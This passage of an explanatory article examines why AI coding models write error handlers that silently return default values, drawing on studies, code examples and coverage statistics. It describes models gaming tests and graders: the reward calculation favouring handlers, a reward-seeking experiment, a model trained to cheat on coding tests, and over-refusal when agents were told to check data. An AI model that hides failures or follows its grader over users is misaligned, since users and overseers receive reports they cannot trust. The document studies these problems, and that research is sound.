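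Karpathy blamed reinforcement learning for the excessive error handling and jokingly asked for better rewards when exceptions occur, but said he did not know what AI companies do in training. The only example was a joke about an agent dividing one number by another. One programmer replied that models insert fake values so that a function can never fail, and another wanted to see the prompt behind the example.

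*Beware LLMs' pathological guardrailing*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that reinforcement learning penalizes failures that are easy to detect, such as crashes and failed tests, so models learn to write code that hides them. Its evidence that this has happened "almost universally" is one invented example and its author's experience. In the example, a function queries a database for a number and returns 0 if the query fails.

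### A failed query that returns 0

Here is a similar function for an online shop, in Python, where `except` does the job of `catch`:

```
def units_in_stock(db, item):
    try:
        rows = db.query("SELECT units FROM stock WHERE item = ?", item)
        return rows[0].units
    except Exception:
        return 0
```

If the programmer got the table's name wrong and it is actually `inventory`, every query fails and the function returns 0 for every item. A test that the shop's page loads will still pass, and so will a test that a sold-out item shows 0 units. Only a test with an item in stock would reveal the mistake. Without the `try` block, all three tests would fail, and the error message would probably name the missing table.

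Returning 0 is worse than crashing for anyone who relies on the number, because 0 is sometimes the correct count. The page shows everything as sold out, and a program that reorders stock buys goods the shop already has. Even with the right table name, the function returns 0 if the connection is lost or if the item is misspelled, since a misspelled item has no first row to read. The LessWrong version also logs a warning, which helps a person who reads the log, but the calling program still receives 0.

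Some error handling would make sense here. The page could catch a connection error and show the stock level as unknown, while the reordering program should probably stop. Neither can do this if the function returns 0 for every failure.

AI agents are also bad at noticing such numbers. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) tested three versions of GPT-5.6 on tasks where a tool returned faulty data without an error. The models reported a wrong count in 59.0% to 89.4% of these runs. Instructions to check the data themselves reduced this rate to 4.5% but also lowered their accuracy on sound data from 92.1% to 20.4%, apparently because they mostly refused to answer. Careless handlers didn't cause these faults, but an agent that receives an invented 0 faces much the same problem.

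### Why a reward might favor the handler

To see how training could cause this, suppose 10% of a model's programs contain a fault that raises an exception, and in half of those cases the tests would accept a default value instead. Without handlers, 90% of the programs pass. If every program catches all exceptions and returns a default, the pass rate rises to 95% (90% + 10% × 50%). Reinforcement learning would then make the handlers more common, even though they don't fix the faults.

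Some published training methods treat a crash differently from a wrong answer. *RLTF* (2023) puts exceptions in a separate category of error. *SecureCodeRL* (2026) gives partial credit for running stably before requiring the correct output, so a program that prints a wrong 0 can score higher than one that crashes. These methods show that training can create an incentive to add error handlers, but not that it has made handlers more common in the leading models, whose rewards are mostly not public. A test that expects an error would also remove the advantage of returning 0, because a function that did so would fail.

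People who judge code by reading it may encourage the same habit. *AppForge* (2025), a benchmark for building Android apps, describes one app in which GPT-5 added null checks, layers of fallbacks and a catch-all handler. It presents these as a strength and notes that they went beyond the basic requirements. If human raters share that view, models could learn to add handlers from ratings alone.

### What the counts of handlers measure

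The largest count comes from two software companies, GitClear and GitKraken, which analyzed 623 million code changes from 2023 to 2026. According to LeadDev's *Code maintainability plummets in the AI coding era* (2026), the density of code that can mask errors was 47% higher in 2026 than in the base year. Such code includes catch blocks, placeholder methods and safe-navigation operators, which return null instead of raising an error when an object is missing.

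AI assisted only about a quarter of the commits. If commits were all the same size and people's habits hadn't changed, the AI-assisted ones would need about 2.9 times the original density to produce the whole rise. That is possible, but LeadDev gives no separate figure for them. The measure also doesn't separate useful handlers from harmful ones.

Figures from another company, CodeRabbit, which sells automated code review, point to missing error handling. Loker (2025), in *Our new report*, says that gaps in error handling were nearly twice as common in AI-written pull requests (proposed changes to a project) as in human ones. Help Net Security's *AI code looks fine until the review starts* adds that null-pointer risks followed the same pattern.

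*Assessing the Quality and Security of AI-Generated Code* (2025) found a related fault in code from Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.2 90B, which often threw Java's general `Exception` instead of a specific type. The calling code then has to catch the general type, which makes it harder to handle a lost connection differently from a bug.

None of these sources counts handlers that hide a failure. Counting them would require someone to judge what each handler does with the error, because a catch block that adds details and passes the error on looks much like one that returns 0.

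### A handler is not a check

Code can have too much error handling and still lack a necessary check. These lines do the same job as the copy in the install snippet:

```
try:
    shutil.copy("config.example", "config")
except Exception:
    pass
```

The handler catches every ordinary error and ignores it, so if the template is missing, the user never finds out. But overwriting an edited `config` raises no error, so the handler doesn't run in that case. Three of these four lines deal with errors, but none checks whether `config` already exists.

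A catch-all handler is also easier to write than a defensive check, because it looks the same around a file, a database or a division, and its author doesn't have to know what might go wrong. A defensive check has to test for a particular condition, such as an empty list or an existing file. A model could therefore learn to add catch-all handlers as a general habit and still omit conditions, as the small models in the study by Li and colleagues did.

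Models may also be better at predicting exceptions than their default answers suggest. In *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, GPT-5.2 correctly predicted the result for about 15% of inputs that raise an exception. Adding an example and an instruction to consider exceptions raised this to about 81%. The original prompt didn't mention exceptions, so part of the low score may reflect a narrow reading of the task.

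Careless error handling can even disable existing checks. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) describes an audit program in a working agent system that counted failed checks but ignored crashed ones, then reported that all its conditions held. In a later case, 67 checks ran no code for months because their code was stored under a different field name from the one the program read. The developers found out only when a deliberate fault failed to trigger a new check.

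### Handlers that no test runs

The miss rates given earlier for agents' error handling come from 213 Java and 1,664 Python pull requests that the projects had accepted. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* also measured how often tests missed other kinds of lines the agents added.

| Type of line | Java lines | Not run by any test | Python lines | Not run by any test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
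| Try/catch | 43 | 86.0% | 1,356 | 81.0% |
| Raising an exception | 80 | 67.5% | 536 | 82.3% |
| Function or method call | 403 | 36.7% | 4,516 | 73.6% |
| `if` | 308 | 13.3% | 3,094 | 62.5% |
| Assignment | 671 | 16.1% | 9,472 | 63.1% |

The contrast is large in Java, but the 86.0% comes from only 43 lines. Python has many more lines and a much smaller contrast, because the tests missed most of the other code too. They missed a few rarer types of Python line even more often than error handling, including 90.2% of `continue` lines, which skip to the next round of a loop. Half of the pull requests that changed the program itself did not change its tests.

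Human-written projects don't test failures thoroughly either. Hora and Fraser (2026), in *Exceptional Behaviors*, ran the test suites of 25 widely used Python systems and recorded every exception. Only 21.4% of the 5,372 methods that ran raised one. In the typical method that did, about one call in ten raised an exception. For example, only three of the tests' 221 calls to a calendar function used an invalid month.

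These figures can't serve as a human baseline for the agents because Hora and Fraser counted methods and calls, not lines. Also, some methods don't need to raise exceptions, while others normally raise one almost every time they run. A fair comparison would measure line coverage for human and agent pull requests in the same projects.

### Models that expect a reward for handlers

One experiment directly addresses whether expected rewards change how much error handling a model writes. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, changed what models believed about their grader, the program that scores their answers during reinforcement learning.

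The researchers used a language model to write thousands of fictional documents, such as memos and style guides. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on documents in which the grader prefers try/except blocks with a fallback value, while users prefer code that stops as soon as something is wrong. They fine-tuned a second copy on documents with these preferences swapped. If the first copy writes more try/except blocks with fallback values than the second, the model is following the grader over the users.

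Suppose the two copies used try/except in 60% and 30% of their programs, a gap of 30 percentage points. Højmark and colleagues mainly report log-odds, a scale on which the same percentage-point change is larger near 0% or 100%. In log-odds, the gap is ln(0.6/0.4) - ln(0.3/0.7), or about 1.25.

The experiment also covered two neutral style choices, quotation marks and how a program builds lists. Redwood Research, a safety organization, trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b in a way that taught it to cheat on coding tests. On short Python tasks, the model then followed the grader much more strongly than before on all three choices, including try/except. The grader's influence also grew over four stages of a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3, but that result is an average across the three choices, with no separate figure for try/except.

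A belief about what people want could have a similar effect. The researchers trained another version of gpt-oss-120b to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents saying the leadership wanted try/except. When the researchers asked the model to replace one word with another in a list of sentences, it planned a separate handler for each step.

These results make the reward explanation more plausible, because a model that expects credit for handlers may write more of them, but they don't show that any company's grader gives such credit. The o3 run also doesn't suggest that reinforcement learning itself made handlers more common. Before the models saw the fictional documents, their rates of try/except on short tasks were similarly close to 0% or 100% at all four stages. But this was a single run, and a model has little reason to hide a failure on a short task.

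The study calls the try/except style "defensive", but the alternative includes `assert`, which stops the program if a condition is false. A model that moves toward the "defensive" style could be replacing checks with error handlers. The documents described preferences without showing models acting on them, which suggests that written advice about error handling can influence a model, as code examples can.

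### Asking for visible failures

The LessWrong post describes giving coding agents standing instructions to fail early and visibly, pass errors up to the calling code and never invent default values. A commenter also has the model review its own changes and replace placeholder values with descriptive errors, because it often doesn't follow every instruction the first time. Neither the post nor the comment reports a measured result.

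One of the instructions tells the agent to assume that data exists when it is "fairly certain", and to leave out unnecessary existence checks. That is reasonable for a required database column, but an agent that did the same in an installation script might drop the check that protects an edited `config`.

*Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) contains more precise instructions. The agent should check inputs where they enter the program, choose a deliberate response to each bad condition and keep the checks few. It should then confirm that valid inputs still work, since a check that rejects a valid case is a new bug. The stock function could follow this advice with one check and no handler:

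```
def units_in_stock(db, item):
    rows = db.query("SELECT units FROM inventory WHERE item = ?", item)
    if not rows:
        raise KeyError(item)
    return rows[0].units
```

A misspelled item now raises an error that names it, and a lost connection raises its own error, which the page and the reordering program can each handle differently. The function returns 0 only when the database lists the item as sold out.
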